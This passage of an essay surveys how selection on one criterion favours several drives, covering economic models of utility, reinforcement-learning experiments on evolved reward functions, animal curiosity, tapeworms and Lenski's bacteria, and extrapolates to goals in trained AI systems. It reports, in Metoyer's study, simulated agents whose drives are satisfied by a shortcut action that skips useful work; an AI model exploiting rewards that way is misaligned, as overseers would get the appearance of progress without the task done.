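The result depends on the assumption that a person must use the same rule to turn every clue into an estimate, even if clues about hunting are reliable and clues about famine are not. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic, but they think it represents a real limit. Mutations can easily make some people like carrots a little more than others do, and selection then favours whoever does better, however complicated the way carrots improve health. Building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would take a far longer series of lucky mutations. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that even a summary of current nutritional knowledge would run to thousands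 of pages, and it would probably guide people less well than their tastes do.

Under this assumption, they prove that the best value of *y* satisfies

E(*p* − *q* | estimated *p* − estimated *q* = −*y*) = 0

The left side is the average true advantage of accepting, taken over the cases where a person with that taste is exactly undecided. At the best *y*, the person is undecided just where a perfect judge of the same clues would be. So the best *y* is zero if the person's estimates are right on average at the point of indecision. Someone who understood the causes and probabilities perfectly would therefore do best wanting only success, since any further taste would only make some choices worse, but for anyone else a taste for the act itself almost always helps.

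In one case, eating succeeds with probability *p*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and which the person knows exactly. Going without food always succeeds with probability 1/3, but the person's clue about this is just a random number between 0 and 1. A person with no taste for food then succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste, *y* = 1/3, raises the success rate to about 52.5%, a little less than half the way to the 55.6% that perfect knowledge would give. The taste makes the person eat more often, which prevents more mistakes than it causes.

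The strength of a taste for an act depends on how far people misjudge the act when they are undecided about it, so a strong taste does not necessarily mean that the act is very valuable. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that courtship needs no taste of its own if people enjoy sex and know what leads to it. By contrast, people can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, presumably because they hardly ever have a good reason not to blink.

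People also judge the same thing more reliably in some circumstances than in others. An ancestor's judgement that a hunting trip was too dangerous was probably sound, because hunting conditions changed and hunters could observe them. The judgement that food was plentiful enough to leave a steak uneaten was less reliable, since a famine could still come the next year. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can then favour a moderate liking for steak together with displeasure at leaving one that is within reach. This displeasure is an additional motive, and it works against dieters today.

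### Inherited taste and local knowledge

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) models a person who reasons perfectly but lacks information, whereas the person in Samuelson and Swinkels's model misreads clues. Some facts, such as the position of prey, are available only on the spot. Others, such as the benefit of fatty food, stayed constant throughout evolutionary time, so selection could act on them although no individual knew them. Rayo and Robson offer smell as an example. People are not born knowing that a couple's immune systems affect their children's health, yet mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good to each other.

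If people knew both kinds of fact, wanting offspring would be enough. They do not, but Rayo and Robson prove that under certain conditions an inherited utility function can still lead them to the same choice as a fully informed person. This function is the number of offspring plus a separate term for each kind of action. A person deciding how much to eat, rest and travel needs three of these terms, because ancestral experience provides different information about each. This gives a reason to expect many drives where there are many kinds of decision.

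Rayo and Robson note that the theorem's formula is not unique. The number of offspring itself depends on what people do and on the circumstances, so a different formula that leaves out offspring could produce the same choices. The theorem therefore need not mean that people want offspring as such, a description that fits them only loosely. Except in special cases, though, Rayo and Robson rule out a utility function that consists of offspring alone.

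They also calculate how strong an inherited taste should be. Suppose someone has to decide how much of a food to eat. Let *s* be the best amount according to ancestral experience and *t* the best amount according to what the person can see. In their simplest case the best choice is

λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the precision of the inherited information as a share of the total. When λ is close to 1, the taste should almost dictate the choice, and when it is close to 0 the person should decide almost freely. Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger overall because the hiker meets so many of them, but polar bears cause more fear. There is almost never a good reason to approach a polar bear, whereas there are many good reasons to cross a river, and only the hiker can judge whether a particular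 crossing is safe.

The two foods from the earlier example show the same trade-off. Suppose that B is the better food in a quarter of all places. People with no inherited taste for either, who try each food once, choose correctly two thirds of the time. A liking for A strong enough to override every trial raises this to 75%, but a mild liking that only decides ties raises it to 78%. The strong liking would be best if B were better in fewer than one place in five. If each food were better in half of all places, an inherited taste for either would not help.

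### When several drives pay

In these models, three conditions make it pay to have several drives instead of a single desire for offspring.

Selection favours separate drives only if the individual is at least partly ignorant of how its actions lead to offspring. If it can see the whole chain from an act to its consequences, a separate desire for the act is useless or harmful. As courtship shows, a single drive can cover every step that the individual understands.

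The argument for several drives depends on feedback about reproduction being rare or late. Samuelson and Swinkels use this condition to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. They imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and otherwise gives no sign of snakes, and a poisonous mushroom that kills in 2 cases out of 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very sick. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but survivors learn from the sickness to stop eating it. Someone who crosses the swamp a thousand times has a 63% chance of dying and gets no warning beforehand. Because learning protects people well enough from mushrooms, selection more strongly favours an inborn fear of snakes.

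Selection can favour an act only if the act's link to reproduction is stable over many generations. But if the best response in each situation were also stable, fixed behaviour would work just as well as drives. Drives are most useful when a goal keeps its value but the way to reach it keeps changing, as with food that is always nourishing but never in the same place for long.

### Objections to the models

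In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) describes individuals who face something like two slot machines with unknown payouts. They do well if they have the right utility function and follow the simple rule of playing the machines alternately, keeping a running total of the difference, and committing to one machine when that total is large enough. The philosopher Jack Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors ever faced such a problem or competed with animals whose choices were wholly fixed.

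Vromen also thinks the rule requires too much memory. An animal with no memory might stay with a machine after a satisfying result and switch after a disappointing one, and it could keep switching forever, even with the right utility function. He concludes that Robson has explained the advantage of intelligence but not the origin of preferences. This is a good objection to the models as a history of how drives began, but a weaker one to their explanation of why drives remained useful in animals that could already remember and plan.

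According to Vromen, Robson also treats learning as a blank slate, as if genes could fix what people want but not what they learn easily. Rayo and Robson's later paper partly answers this objection. Monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but they quickly become afraid after seeing another monkey react fearfully to one. Teaching them to fear flowers in the same way is much harder. Rayo and Robson explain this by a preference for copying others, which should be stronger where the inherited information is more precise. Vromen's suggestion that genes bias the learning itself would explain the monkeys' behaviour equally well.

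In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, the computer scientists Korb and Brumley (2015) accept that a taste fills the gap between what people predict and what is true, but they reject the idea that its strength therefore has nothing to do with how much the act helps reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels hardly claim this, since they write that acts with a large expected value will tend to carry a large utility. Rayo and Robson came closer to claiming it. In the abstract of a 2013 version of their paper, the strength of a preference depends on both an outcome's importance and the individual's ignorance of it, while the 2014 version mentions only the degree of ignorance.

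Korb and Brumley simulated a population of agents that repeatedly chose between two actions. When the agents underestimated one action's success, those with a stronger taste for it had slightly more offspring on average, and when they overestimated it, slightly fewer. But the correlations were only about 0.012 in either direction, so we can't conclude much about people from them. Korb and Brumley also criticise Samuelson and Swinkels for leaving out memory and for counting only an individual's own offspring, not the effects on relatives. Counting relatives would change what success means in the model, but it would not obviously make people better at predicting success.

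They suggest that feelings evolved before prediction because feelings need neither memory nor learning. In one set of simulations, agents initially underestimated the better action. When prediction could evolve from the start, the average taste for that action reached 0.63. When prediction began to evolve only after 150 steps, the taste reached 0.84, close to the 0.88 it reached when prediction never evolved. So an already established taste largely persisted as predictions improved. However, the chances of success were fixed throughout each run, and an agent that liked the better action too much was at no disadvantage. Samuelson and Swinkels regard this case as trivial because selection can simply reward the right action.

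### Applying the conditions to a narrow task

The economists were writing about people, so applying their conditions to AI training is an extrapolation. Here, training is the principal and the trained system is the agent.

A new neural network has no information about which actions lead to a high score, so the condition of ignorance holds at first even for a narrow task. But a narrow task is stable, often more so than anything in nature. If it is also simple enough, training can install the right response to each situation, and the network needs nothing like a drive.

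Frequent feedback weakens the case for drives. A system that can try each option thousands of times and see the score has no small-sample problem, and training can correct a preference for the wrong option before it does much harm. But a score at the end of each attempt does not help the system choose a step in the middle of one. Robson's example is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, which could examine all the combinations of moves only a short way ahead, so it had to score the pieces and features of the position. Robson compares the total score to a utility function.

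Thus even a narrow task can make several intermediate goals useful if it is complicated enough. But in these models a taste spreads only if it corrects some error about success. This is a further reason to expect a system trained only on chess to acquire goals about the board.

A system that understands its objective may still need drives, because knowing what earns a high score is different from knowing which actions will achieve it. A desire for descendants alone would be enough only for a creature that knew both. A chess player who knows that checkmate wins still needs some way to judge a position twenty moves earlier. Knowing the objective also doesn't make anyone want it. Some biologists understand inclusive fitness and still decide to have no children.

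Samuelson and Swinkels's result suggests that a system able to foresee the consequences of its actions throughout training would score at least as well by wanting only the objective as by having any mixture of drives. But when several utility functions lead to the same choices, selection does not favour one over another. Rayo and Robson accept this for human evolution and suggest that the mechanism we have may be a "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", a historical accident that did not reduce reproduction. Likewise, a system that formed its drives early and learned to foresee consequences later could keep those drives, provided they did not lower its score in training.

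## Simulated foragers scored only on food

The economists worked out on paper which wants would spread. Computer scientists have studied the same question by simulating animals with different rewards and measuring how much each one eats in its lifetime. The simulated worlds are tiny and only food is scored, so these experiments combine a simple criterion with a narrow domain, which human evolution did not.

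### How the simulated animals learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its situation, or state, and chooses an action. The action leads to a new state, and a *reward function* gives that state a number, the reward. The agent looks for a way of choosing actions that brings in as much reward as possible over time. Many agents do this by storing an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent corrects the estimate after every step:

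new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)]

Here *r* is the latest reward, *s*′ is the state the agent has reached, and the maximum is over the actions *b* it could take next. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later reward count for less. After the agent has eaten somewhere, the square next to the food gains value, then the square before that, and so on back along the path. If the path is long, this takes many repetitions.

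The theory of reinforcement learning does not explain where the reward function comes from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed that evolution supplies it. An animal finds food in the outside world, but the signal that makes eating rewarding arises in its own brain, so selection can change which events produce the signal. They therefore separate the reward function, from which the agent learns, from a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life afterwards. The best reward function is

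best *r* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)], where *M* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *M*⟩

An agent *A* learns from reward function *r* during one life in a world *M*, drawn at random from a range of worlds *P*. The history *h* records that life, and *F*(*h*) is its fitness, such as the number of meals the agent ate. E is the average over many worlds and lives, and "arg max" means the *r* that makes this average largest. The best *r* depends on *A* as well as on the worlds, so two agents that learn in different ways may need different rewards to reach the same fitness.

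One of the candidates for *r* is always the fitness-based reward, which the agent gets only for events that count toward fitness. The best reward function therefore cannot do worse than the fitness-based one, and the experiments test whether it does better. Singh and colleagues searched for the best function without simulating mutation and inheritance. In the two experiments with Q-learning agents, they measured the average fitness of each function in a long list over many simulated lives. They also tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration for each function and kept the best result, so bad settings alone do not explain why the fitness-based rewards did worse.

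### Thirst

The first world is a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner has food and another has water, and these locations vary between lives but stay fixed within a life. Eating relieves an agent's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step, so it has to keep going back to the water.

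Rewards in this world could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. That makes four combinations, and by giving each a value between −1 and 1 Singh and colleagues obtained 3,240 reward functions. They tested them over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the penalty for thirst is 0.04, the difference between −0.01 and −0.05. Many reward functions outperformed the best fitness-based one, and all of them penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value gave any advantage. Some functions made the agent drink far more often, but it then ate too rarely.

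An agent without the penalty has to discover that a drink in one corner makes a meal possible in another, and it gets no reward for the drink until it has walked across the grid and eaten. With the penalty, drinking brings an immediate benefit because it ends the thirst. Singh and colleagues describe this as the general role of evolved rewards, which turn a distant pressure on fitness into an immediate pressure on behaviour. The agents inherit only the dislike of thirst, and each has to learn for itself where the water is, much as Robson and Robalino's forager had to find its own food.

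The simplest fitness-based reward, 1 or some other positive number for having eaten and 0 for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the cause is a lack of exploration. Their agents start with value estimates close to zero. If an ordinary hungry step carries a small penalty, every action the agent has tried soon looks worse than the ones it has not, so it keeps trying new ones. A reward of zero does not have this effect. A small constant penalty was therefore useful, although fitness includes no such penalty.

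### Boxes with no food in them

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives a fuller account of a second world, which has the same grid but two boxes instead of food and water. A closed box contains prey. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the prey escapes unless the agent eats it in that step. At each step, an open box has a 0.1 probability of closing with new prey inside. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and the state of each box.

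In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so it could not gain fitness during that time. The researchers meant this as an extreme form of childhood, in which an animal can play but has nothing to gain yet.

Even then, the best reward function favoured opening boxes. The agent usually received −0.05 for a hungry step, but only −0.01 if it had just opened a box. Opening a box was still penalised, but less than anything else the hungry agent could do. (In the version with food throughout, the best function gave a hungry agent a positive reward for a half-open box, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the other box.) During the first half of its life, when there was no food, the agent learned where the boxes were and how to reach and open them. Once food appeared, it ate at a nearly constant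 rate. An agent with the best fitness-based reward received −0.01 for every hungry step, whatever it did with the boxes, and began to learn that boxes mattered only at step 10,000.

The best reward function also gave a larger reward for a meal when both boxes were open (0.5) than when only one was (0.3). An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk between boxes takes fewer than ten, so an agent does best by going back and forth and eating from both. Agents with the best reward function did this, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat.

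### Worms the agent cannot see

The third world has only nine squares, in three corridors that are closed at the right-hand end. A worm lies at the end of one of them. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only from the same square.

This agent plans with a model of the world instead of using Q-learning. It builds the model by counting how often each action has led from one observation to another, then works out the best course of action according to the model. Its planning is thorough, but the model rests on the false assumption that the agent's current observation is all there is to know. The agent's past also matters, because a corridor it has just searched must still be empty.

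Singh and colleagues gave the agent a reward with two parts:

*r* = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action on the same square in the same condition. The second part is a reward for novelty, close to 1 for something the agent has not done for a long time and 0 for something it did one step ago. The fitness-based reward has β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.

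Over lives of 10,000 steps, an agent with the fitness-based reward ate 1.1 worms on average, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The agent with the best reward function (β₁ = 0.147, β₂ = 0.989) ate 408.7.

The agent rewarded only for food did so badly because its model predicted food where it had found food before. The next worm is never in the same place, so an agent that keeps returning there will never eat again, which is consistent with its average of 1.1 worms. The random agent at least left the corridor sometimes. The novelty reward kept the agent searching one corridor after another throughout its life, although its model was just as wrong.

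The winning agent got even less of its reward from food than the difference between β₁ and β₂ suggests. Eating 408.7 worms at 0.147 each gave it about 60 units of reward over a lifetime, whereas novelty could give it nearly 9,900. It still needed the reward for eating, because without it the agent would have eaten worms only as a way of trying something new.

### Extra rewards make up for an agent's limits

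Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the explanation by varying one of the agent's limits, the number of steps it could plan ahead. They used the corridors again but let the agent see the worm. An agent that planned zero steps moved at random whatever its reward. Eight steps are enough to reach and eat the worm from any square, so an agent that planned at least that far did as well as possible with a reward for food alone. Between these extremes, an agent too far from the worm to foresee a meal had no reason to prefer one move to another, and a reward for novelty made it search systematically instead of wandering. In some cases, the better reward helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

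They then hid the worm again and compared the novelty-seeking agent with one that kept track of which corridors it had already checked. At the rates they report, in 200,000 steps the food-only agent would eat about two worms, the random agent about 1,200, the novelty-seeker about 14,900 and the agent with the better memory about 23,100. Novelty-seeking made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

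The best drive depended on the agent's limits. In another world, the agent could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room in the middle. Its model predicted that if it entered the room on one side it would sometimes come out on the other, so it kept going in and out of the same door. The best reward function included a strong penalty for places where the agent's predictions had recently been wrong. With this penalty, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step. The agent with the fitness-based reward ate 0.0138, and the best possible agent that goes round ate 0.0903. In his doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) likens this kind of penalty to anxiety.

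The same penalty worked in a world with a large fan that blew the agent away from the worm, which the agent's model also could not represent. With the reward function that was best in the dark-room world, the agent ate 0.0782 worms per step, almost as many as with the one chosen for the windy world (0.0806) and more than twice as many as with the fitness-based reward (0.0335). So a drive that compensates for a weakness in the animal can be useful in worlds other than the one it was selected in, as long as the weakness causes trouble there too.

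Sorg and colleagues had designed most of these worlds to expose a particular limit. As a check, they also used a standard problem in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a certain height. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip helped it learn faster at nearly every setting they tried.

Singh and colleagues point out, however, that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough if the agent had enough time to learn, the world's rules did not change, and the agent's learning method and view of the world guaranteed that it would eventually find the best behaviour. They quote a similar result from Samuelson and Swinkels about people who fully understand the world. Singh and colleagues also note that fitness accumulates over a whole life, so the speed of learning usually matters more than how well the agent ends up behaving.

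A programmer who wants an agent to learn faster can add *shaping rewards*, extra rewards designed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their influence fades as the agent learns, whereas the rewards in these experiments can permanently change what the agent does. An interest in boxes that faded might have disappeared before the food arrived, and the forager in the corridors needs to keep exploring until it dies. Sorg's thesis gives the example of a programmer who wants a chess program to win but also rewards it for taking the queen, since wins are too rare to learn from easily. This gives the program a goal that its designer doesn't share but that helps it win.

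### Drives for what the world contained

In each of these worlds, agents were scored only on eating, yet the best reward functions contained a dislike of thirst, a liking for opening boxes, a taste for novelty and an aversion to confusing places. These drives were not mistakes of the selection process, because agents that had them scored higher than agents rewarded only for eating. This is good evidence that a simple criterion can favour several drives even in a narrow domain, and it does not depend on any peculiarity of human history.

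But the thirst penalty and the liking for boxes both concern objects in the grid that affected how much the agent could eat. A drive related to something that didn't, such as company or the colour of the walls, would have given the agent no advantage.

The experiments could not have shown such a drive in any case, because the researchers decided in advance what a reward could depend on. In the first world it could depend on hunger and thirst but not, for example, on the agent's location. In the corridors, Singh and colleagues included novelty because they expected systematic exploration to help. The search gave novelty a surprisingly large weight, but it could not have introduced novelty if the researchers had left it out. Natural selection was not limited to factors chosen in advance, so primates could come to care about social standing without anyone having listed it as a possibility.

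The taste for novelty gives the most support to the strong conclusion about wide-ranging goals. Its formula does not mention worms or corridors, so an agent with this taste would also have a reason to explore a city. Human curiosity is general in the same way. But the agent could only look for new combinations of the actions and observations it was capable of, so how widely it would explore depends on abilities it had no opportunity to acquire in its nine squares.

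Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that evolution's one minimal criterion, surviving long enough to reproduce, can lead to organisms that do well at many things at once, such as flying, seeing and hearing, but only if the process is open-ended enough and keeps generating novelty. They draw on biology and earlier work on evolutionary algorithms and report no new experiment. A search through 3,240 fixed reward functions clearly does not meet their condition.

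### Rewards that evolve by birth and death

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated prey and predators without a score set by the researchers. The animals gain energy by eating, lose it by living and moving, and die if it runs out. Those with enough energy are likely to have offspring, which inherit the parent's reward function with small random changes but none of its learned behaviour. The reward function has four weights, for eating, moving, being near prey and being near predators, all close to zero in the first generation.

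After some 500 generations of prey, the reward for eating was strongly positive in all five runs, and the prey also liked moving. In most runs the majority came to find predators unpleasant, but in two of the five most prey found them attractive, and these prey also strongly liked being near one another. In one run, two lineages with different drives lived side by side for millions of steps. One relied on staying in groups and the other on turning away from predators, and the second eventually outnumbered the first. The same criterion in the same world could favour different drives, depending on chance events in a population's history and on what the rest of the population was doing.

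Some seemingly perverse results make sense given how the animals got their food. Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from an animal, a serious injury. In all five runs that the population survived, the animals evolved a liking for pits. They ate the food elsewhere, so the remaining food tended to lie around the pits, and going near them was a risky but reasonable way to eat. Among predators with an especially wide bite, the reward for catching prey often became negative. Kanagawa and Doya think restraint may have kept such predators from exhausting their prey, and in one run a greedy population did die out. That explanation is uncertain because they left the runs that ended in extinction out of their comparisons, and five runs are few.

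The simulated animals developed social drives even though no one scored them for sociability. But their world included other animals from the start, and nearness to them was one of the four things the reward could depend on.

### Learned rewards in new conditions

Other researchers have replaced the long list of candidates with methods that learn a reward function. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, adjusted one gradually over many simulated lifetimes. The resulting rewards encouraged useful exploration, and they also worked for other kinds of agents and in worlds whose rules had changed. Their explanation is that a reward function contains what an agent should strive for, while learned behaviour contains only how to get it in one particular world. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) describes a search through small computer programs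 that calculate a reward for curiosity, a much larger space than a few weights. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), the reward function is itself a learning agent, whose actions are the rewards it gives. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an evolutionary search for the best way to change the balance between curiosity and task reward during training. No reward function of this kind works everywhere yet. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports some progress but notes that each existing one fails in characteristic ways.

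Most of this work measures how well a reward function helps. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, also tested what happens when the world offers a way to satisfy the drives without doing anything useful. His agents live in small rooms with keys, doors and boxes, and have four needs, for seeing something new, picking an object up, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Each need starts at 0.5, and the reward is the fall in the total

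*V* = Σ *w* × (need)²

where each need has its own weight *w*. A search over the weights, and over how fast each need falls and returns, scored 240 sets of drives by how well agents learned two tasks. Metoyer then tried the winning set on a third task that had played no part in the search. Its agents had an average success rate of 0.457 over the course of training, compared with 0.004 for agents that received only the task's own reward. Only 4 of 20 agents mastered the task, however, while all 20 did so with a hand-made reward that singled out the right key and the right door.

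To test the shortcut, he returned to one of the original tasks and added an action that set all four needs to zero without penalty, much as sucralose satisfies a liking for sweetness without providing sugar. With the winning weights, *V* is about 0.64 at the start, which is the most reward the drives can give in a whole attempt. Using the action once at the start collects all of it. Three of the four needs never return within an attempt, so there is then no reward left for picking up the key or opening the door. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents without any of these drives.

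Metoyer concludes that a search of this kind "selects for the environments it is shown, including what they leave out". His study covers one set of drives and one task with the shortcut. Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so the study does not show agents obsessed with the button. They seem to have lost the guidance the drives used to give and learned little in its place.

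## Animals and bacteria that became specialists

Natural selection has applied the same criterion to every living species. It has produced both humans, some of whom study number theory, and tapeworms, which absorb food and produce eggs, so differences in the breadth of their behaviour must have another cause. The simulated foragers suggest one, because every drive that helped them concerned something that affected how much they ate. The more kinds of problem an animal's ancestors faced, the broader its interests should then be. On this view, human motives are broad because the human environment was open-ended, and an AI system trained in a small domain would develop a narrower range of behaviour, more like the tapeworm's.

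Biologists can check parts of this account by comparing living species, and by confining a species to one habitat for a very long time and watching what happens.

### Curiosity in zoo animals and parrots

In the 1960s Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges gave zoo animals of more than 100 species wooden blocks, steel chains, wooden dowels, rubber tubing and a crumpled ball of white paper, all roughly scaled to the animal's size. They recorded how often the animals looked at or touched the objects, leaving out accidental contact (Improbable Research, *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)*, 2015). Their study, *Curiosity in Zoo Animals* (1966), covered more than 200 individuals. Carnivores and primates investigated the most, and reptiles showed the least interest. Sambrook and Buchanan-Smith, writing about how captive animals respond to new objects, describe these differences as broadly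 related to the species' ecology.

That is plausible, since carnivores have to find prey that hides, and many primates eat a wide range of foods, some of which need peeling or cracking. But wooden blocks suit animals with hands or paws. A snake explores largely by smell, and could learn a lot about a steel chain without an observer noticing. Primates also differ from reptiles in much besides ecology, such as brain size and body temperature. Because primates share a common ancestor, their curiosity may have evolved only once, and 200 animals amount to far fewer than 200 independent comparisons. Almost fifty years after the study, Improbable Research noted that nobody had repeated it.

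Claudia Mettke-Hofmann and her colleagues reduced the problem of ancestry by comparing only parrots. In a 2002 study of 61 captive species, they placed an unfamiliar object in the birds' own aviary and timed how soon the birds touched it and how long they examined it. In a separate test, they put an object beside the food dish, so a bird had to overcome any fear of it to eat. Species from complex habitats such as forest edges were among the quickest to explore. Island species also tended to explore readily, possibly because islands usually have fewer predators, which makes exploring less risky.

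Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2005), in *Exploration of environmental changes relates to lifestyle*, presented new objects to 10 species of parrot. Resident species, which spend most of their lives in one area, investigated the objects earlier on average than nomadic ones, which follow unpredictable food across many areas. Nomads see more of the world, so a varied environment does not seem to be all that matters for curiosity. The usual explanation is that information is more useful to a resident, which can use what it learns for years, than to a nomad, which will soon be somewhere else. Breadth of diet does seem to matter, however. In *Residency and a broad feeding spectrum are related to extensive spatial exploration* (2012), the parrots that explored space most extensively were residents and species that ate many kinds of food.

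These tests also measure fear of novelty, which Mettke-Hofmann et al. (2020) treat as independent of attraction to novelty, so an animal can have a lot of both. Fear of novelty may help to create specialists. The ornithologist Russell Greenberg found that chestnut-sided warblers, which feed in a narrow range of ways, are warier of unfamiliar objects than the more versatile bay-breasted warblers. He later found a similar difference between swamp sparrows and the more versatile song sparrows. The sparrows were hand-reared, so they had not learned the difference in their natural habitats. *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds* describes a largely untested hypothesis that a young bird goes through a period of interest in new things, then becomes wary, and that the strength of its wariness partly determines how narrow its habits remain.

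If it is right, a species might live in a narrow domain partly because its members avoid new things, as well as avoiding new things because its domain is narrow. Comparisons between living species cannot easily separate these possibilities. Still, the parrots and sparrows are the best evidence here about motives themselves, and they suggest that evolution can readily increase or reduce an existing interest in novelty according to how a species lives.

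### An animal without a gut

The adult pork tapeworm, *Taenia solium*, lives in the human small intestine, where it can grow several metres long. It has no eyes, mouth or gut. Hooks and suckers on its head hold it to the intestinal wall, and it absorbs digested food through its skin, where microscopic projections greatly increase the surface area. Most of its body is a chain of segments, each with male and female reproductive organs. A ripe segment can contain tens of thousands of eggs.

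The tapeworm's free-living flatworm relatives have a mouth and a gut, and many have simple eyes and hunt small animals. The tapeworm's ancestors lost their mouth, gut and eyes after they began to live inside other animals. Tsai, Zarowiecki and colleagues (2013), in *The genomes of four tapeworm species reveal adaptations to parasitism*, found corresponding losses in the genes. Tapeworms lack 34 families of homeobox genes, a class of genes that helps lay out the bodies of nearly all animals. They cannot make fatty acids or cholesterol from simple ingredients, and take both from the host.

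Tapeworms have also gained traits, such as an absorbing skin, extra genes for detoxifying chemicals and ways of surviving the host's immune system. A pork tapeworm's egg has to survive outdoors until a pig swallows it, and the larva then lodges in the pig's muscle until someone eats the pork undercooked. Selection therefore acts on a tapeworm in several environments, but the worm never has to travel to find food or a mate.

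Cuckoos lost a behaviour in a similar way. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests and neither builds a nest nor feeds its young. Its ancestors almost certainly cared for their chicks, as most birds do. Once other species raised the chicks, parental care no longer improved a cuckoo's reproductive success, and the behaviour disappeared. This happened even though the cuckoo flies between Europe and Africa every year, so whether a drive persists seems to depend on whether it still contributes to reproduction, not on the size of the animal's territory.

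Biologists offer two explanations for such losses. One is that the lost feature was a burden. A gut takes energy to build, so a worm that grew less of it could make more eggs. The other is that the feature stopped mattering. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations from a gene that an animal needs, but mutations in a gene that it no longer needs can accumulate until the gene stops working. The tapeworm lost its gut too long ago for anyone to weigh these explanations directly, but biologists have been able to watch the process from the start in bacteria.

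### Lenski's twelve flasks

On 24 February 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski put genetically almost identical cells of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* into twelve flasks. Each held 10 millilitres of liquid, with a small amount of the sugar glucose as the only food the cells could use. The cells use up the glucose within a few hours and stop growing for the rest of the day. Every day someone moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it multiplies a hundredfold (log₂ 100, or about 6.64, doublings). The cells that leave the most descendants under these conditions make up most of the next population, without anyone choosing them as a breeder chooses foxes or hens. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes samples, which it can later revive and compare with their descendants.

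The experiment is still running. According to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the coli* (2025), it restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations, after three years in Texas. At its usual pace, it would have passed 84,000 in July 2026. At 25 years per generation, 82,000 human generations would take about two million years.

An *E. coli* cell that can digest ribose does not want ribose in any sense that matters to the argument from evolution. Lenski's experiment can therefore show how a narrow domain affects the breadth of an organism's functions, but it provides no direct evidence about the breadth of goals. Its major advantage over the parrot example is that Lenski assigned the environment, so the narrow environment clearly came before the specialization.

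By generation 20,000, the bacteria competed about 70% better on glucose than their ancestors. Vaughn Cooper and Lenski (2000) tested the evolved bacteria's ability to use other foods by placing cells in trays whose wells contained different foods and a dye that changes colour when cells respire. Respiration had fallen steeply on many foods. It had fallen on the same foods in many of the twelve populations, and mostly in the early generations, when the bacteria were improving fastest on glucose. Cooper and Lenski concluded that the mutations that improved performance on glucose had also damaged other abilities, an effect biologists call *antagonistic pleiotropy*.

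They also tested the rival explanation, that unused genes had simply decayed. Some populations, called *mutators*, had acquired defects in DNA repair that made them accumulate mutations up to about a hundred times as fast. If decay were the cause, the mutators should have lost many more abilities than the other populations. The mutators had lost only slightly more, and the difference could have been due to chance.

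### A different measurement and a different answer

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test and got the same pattern. But respiration had also fallen on glucose, the one food on which the bacteria were known to have improved. The evolved cells had apparently become worse at changing the colour of the dye in an unshaken tray, so Leiby and Marx measured how fast the cells grew in shaken liquid, the condition used in the experiment itself. Respiration predicted growth poorly, and in 156 of the 702 combinations of strain and food, the cells respired without growing at all.

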